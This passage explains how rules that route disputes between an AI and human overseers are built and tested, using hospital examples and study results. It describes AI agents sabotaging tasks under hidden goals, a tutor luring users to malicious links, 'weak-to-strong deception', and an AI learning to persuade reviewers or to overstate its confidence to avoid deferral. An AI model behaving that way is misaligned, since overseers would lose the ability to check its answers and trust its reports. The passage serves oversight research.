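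One reader of Cotra's post suggested creating the less knowledgeable group artificially, by giving capable people too little time or withholding some of the facts. A hospital could give radiologists ten seconds per scan and use their unhurried readings, made with the help of a CT scan, as the answer key. However, hurried radiologists mostly make slips, which a panel can easily correct. The test would not include the different errors caused by a sign that no radiologist has learned to see.

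### When routing gained almost nothing

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much routing adds when researchers have trusted labels to set it up. The researchers collected 1,886 items on specialist knowledge, factual questions, long texts and deception. In the deception items, the task was to read a conversation and decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer as its response. They also recruited 424 lay raters, 420 of whom passed the attention checks, and collected three to five human answers per item.

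They left out one collection of 300 items because the AI got 98.3% of the test items in it right. They used 40% of the remaining items to calibrate the confidence scores and choose the routing thresholds, which left 952 for the test. The AI was right on 68.9% of these, and the raters' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The best routing method reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone.

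The AI was wrong and the raters right on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy. Since the two accuracies differ by 19 points, the AI must have been right and the raters wrong on about 28% of items. When only one of them was right, it was the AI about three quarters of the time, so a rule has to pick out the other quarter quite precisely to improve on the AI alone.

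Confidence wasn't precise enough, and on the deception items it carried no signal. For all 39 confidence measures the researchers tried, a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one only about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Recalibration can't repair such a measure because it has no signal to recalibrate.

Yet better routing could have helped a lot on some of the deception items. In SHADE-Arena, a collection of transcripts in which an AI agent may be pursuing a hidden harmful goal, the raters and the AI disagreed 60% of the time. Perfect routing would have raised accuracy from 58% to roughly 80%. The raters tended to catch familiar kinds of fraud, while the AI caught sabotage buried in routine steps, such as wrong payment amounts. A rule based on the type of threat might therefore work where a rule based on confidence failed. But Xu and colleagues found these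 patterns by reading items whose answers they already knew, so the patterns still need to be tested on new items.

They also tried to make raters more accurate on the 122 items where the AI was least confident. Individual raters were right 28.4% of the time on their own and 38.3% of the time when they saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations, slightly more often than the AI (37.7%). The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong. The smaller gain was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval (−2.2 to +12.7 points) doesn't rule out a useful effect. Where the AI was wrong, raters adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Experts on a panel who see the AI's explanations could be swayed in the same way and judge it right in disputes where it was wrong.

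In another version, the AI divided each item into smaller questions and passed the ones it was unsure of to people. This produced a wrong answer on every deception item. One item was a conversation in which an AI tutor was trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. The AI split it into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. They had calculated from earlier results that they needed 1,500 items, but only 952 remained for the test. If the true gain from routing were 0.4 points, a study of this size would detect it 5.4% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from chance alone. The raters were not experts, and the researchers tested only one model and one version of each kind of help. The model may also have seen some of the public test items in training, and in one science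 collection the correct answer was always the first option.

### Why routing worked better for fact-checking

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study also led by Rishub Jain, found a larger gain. Human raters and an AI with a search engine judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI gave up to 50 verdicts on each sentence, and the share that agreed served as its confidence. When that share was 62% or less, the majority of human raters decided instead.

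| | Xu and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the test | 952 | 1,918 |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Majority of raters | 49.9% | 80.6% |
| Best routing | 69.3% | 89.3% |
| AI on its low-confidence items | 37.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of raters on the same items | 35.2% | 71.3% |

The last two rows explain most of the difference. Fact-checkers were better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure of, so deferring those 280 sentences gained about 30 correct answers. In the later study, the items that were hard for the AI were just as hard for the raters.

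Jain and colleagues raised overall accuracy to 91.3% by showing raters the AI's search results and quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. This helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. In a later round, however, raters working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped. A deferral rule can therefore go out of date because the overseer has changed, even if the AI has not.

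The gain may also be smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result. Jain and colleagues took their answer key from high-quality human raters. They expect such keys to become harder to collect as AI systems improve, because experts will less often know more than the AI.

### Labelling only the cases that change

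Trusted labels are most useful where the new rule would change the result. Suppose the hospital now follows the AI in every dispute and is deciding whether to adopt the rule that sends type B disputes to the overseer. Both policies give the same result in the agreed cases and in the 90 type A disputes, where both follow the AI, so only the 60 type B disputes affect the comparison. The overseer is right in 42 of them and the AI in 18, so the rule gains 24 correct decisions, or 2.4 percentage points of accuracy over the 1,000 cases.

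If the hospital currently follows the overseer instead, the same rule changes the decision in the 90 type A disputes, where the AI is right in 72 and the overseer in 18. Before it pays for any labels, the hospital therefore has to decide what to compare the rule with.

Labelling only type B disputes takes far fewer labels than labelling cases at random. If the overseer's true share of wins in these disputes is 70%, the hospital needs about 47 labels for an 80% chance of showing that the overseer wins more than half. Type B disputes make up 6% of all cases, so the hospital would have to label about 780 randomly chosen cases to include that many. As with a panel, the hospital should randomly select which of the changed cases to label.

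It may be impossible to settle some of those cases. Suppose biopsies or later outcomes settle 45 of the 60, and the overseer was right in 32 and the AI in 13. Even if the AI was right in all 15 of the others, the overseer would still have been right more often, by 32 to 28. With more unsettled cases, those cases could determine which of the two was right more often, and the hospital would have to fall back on a proxy it did not use in training.

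When there are more than two possible diagnoses, an expert who can't name the right one may still be able to rule one out. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such partial answers, known as complementary labels. Suppose there are four possible diagnoses, and experts rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the AI is wrong, they rule out its answer a third of the time. So if they rule out the AI's answer in 10% of cases, the AI is wrong in about 30%. The calculation fails if the experts mostly rule out the same disease.

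### Signs that the rule is failing

A rule that has only learned the overseer's preferences can score well. If the overseer won 90% of the settled disputes, a rule that always sides with the overseer gets 90% of them right. The hospital should therefore also report how often the rule sides with the AI in disputes the AI won, which is zero for a rule that always sides with the overseer.

Rules can also learn other shortcuts. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared deferral methods on about 101,000 photographs of the back of the eye, 3% of which showed glaucoma. One learned rule mostly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not the model would have misread them. The problem showed in the model's accuracy on the images it kept, which fell as the rule deferred more when it should have risen.

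The learned rules were also hard to control. Slightly changing the penalty for deferring greatly changed how many images they deferred. When Wundram and Baumgartner added visual noise, the rule with the glaucoma shortcut consistently deferred images that the model would have read correctly. On photographs from a different camera, none of the models classified well enough to make testing deferral worthwhile. They found that several methods based on the model's own uncertainty performed better, though one of those also got worse the more it deferred. They tested only two learned rules on one main dataset. They also scored only the images that the model kept, so their results show how well a rule finds the AI's mistakes, but not whether the overseer would have done better on the deferred images.

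A drop in agreement between proxies is another warning. Suppose the panel and an AI referee agreed on 80% of disputes in spring but only 65% in autumn. Either the disputes have changed or at least one proxy's error rates have. The hospital can't tell which from the verdicts alone, so it should settle a new sample of disputes and measure the error rates again.

The deferral rate may also jump after an update to the AI. If the rule used to send 60 of every 1,000 cases to the overseer, the count will usually vary between 45 and 75 by chance. A count of 100 after an update suggests that the new version's confidence scores mean something different, or that it disagrees with the overseer about different kinds of scan than before. The rule can also start deferring different cases while the rate stays the same. Before it switches, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same stored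 scans, list those where the final decision differs, and settle a random sample of them.

### When the AI trains against the proxies

Besides using the proxies to judge the AI's answers, a developer might use them to train the AI, by rewarding it whenever the panel agrees with it. The AI can then earn more reward either by being right more often or by getting better at persuading the panel, and the developer can't tell which from the panel's verdicts.

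Suppose the AI's written explanations become more persuasive but its diagnoses stay equally accurate. The panel still sides with the AI in 55% of the disputes where the AI is right, but it now also does so in 40% of those where the overseer is right, up from 10%. In type B disputes, the share of verdicts for the AI rises from 23.5% to 44.5%. A hospital that still uses the old error rates would estimate q(x), the AI's chance of being right, at 0.77 for these disputes, although the true value is still 0.30. Its rule would then use the AI for every dispute and get 90 right instead of 114.

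Measuring the error rates again would fix the rule. The correct cut-off is now 47.5%, which still separates type B from type A, where the share is now 52%. But the gap between the two types has shrunk from 22.5 points to 7.5, so the hospital would need about nine times as many verdicts to tell them apart equally well.

Some evidence suggests that training can have this effect. Canavan and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback made language models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes related work on "weak-to-strong deception", in which a strong model appears to meet its weaker supervisor's expectations but misbehaves in areas the supervisor can't evaluate. Neither deals with deferral rules, so the size of the effect on q(x) is unknown.

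The AI could also learn to influence the rule. If it earns a reward each time its answer stands, and the rule uses its stated confidence, it can earn more reward by claiming to be sure. The developer should not reward the AI for avoiding deferral, and should keep some proxies and all the settled disputes out of its training. A hidden-answer test can also check for this risk if the hospital trains the AI against the proxies on the tuberculosis task before unlocking the genetic results.
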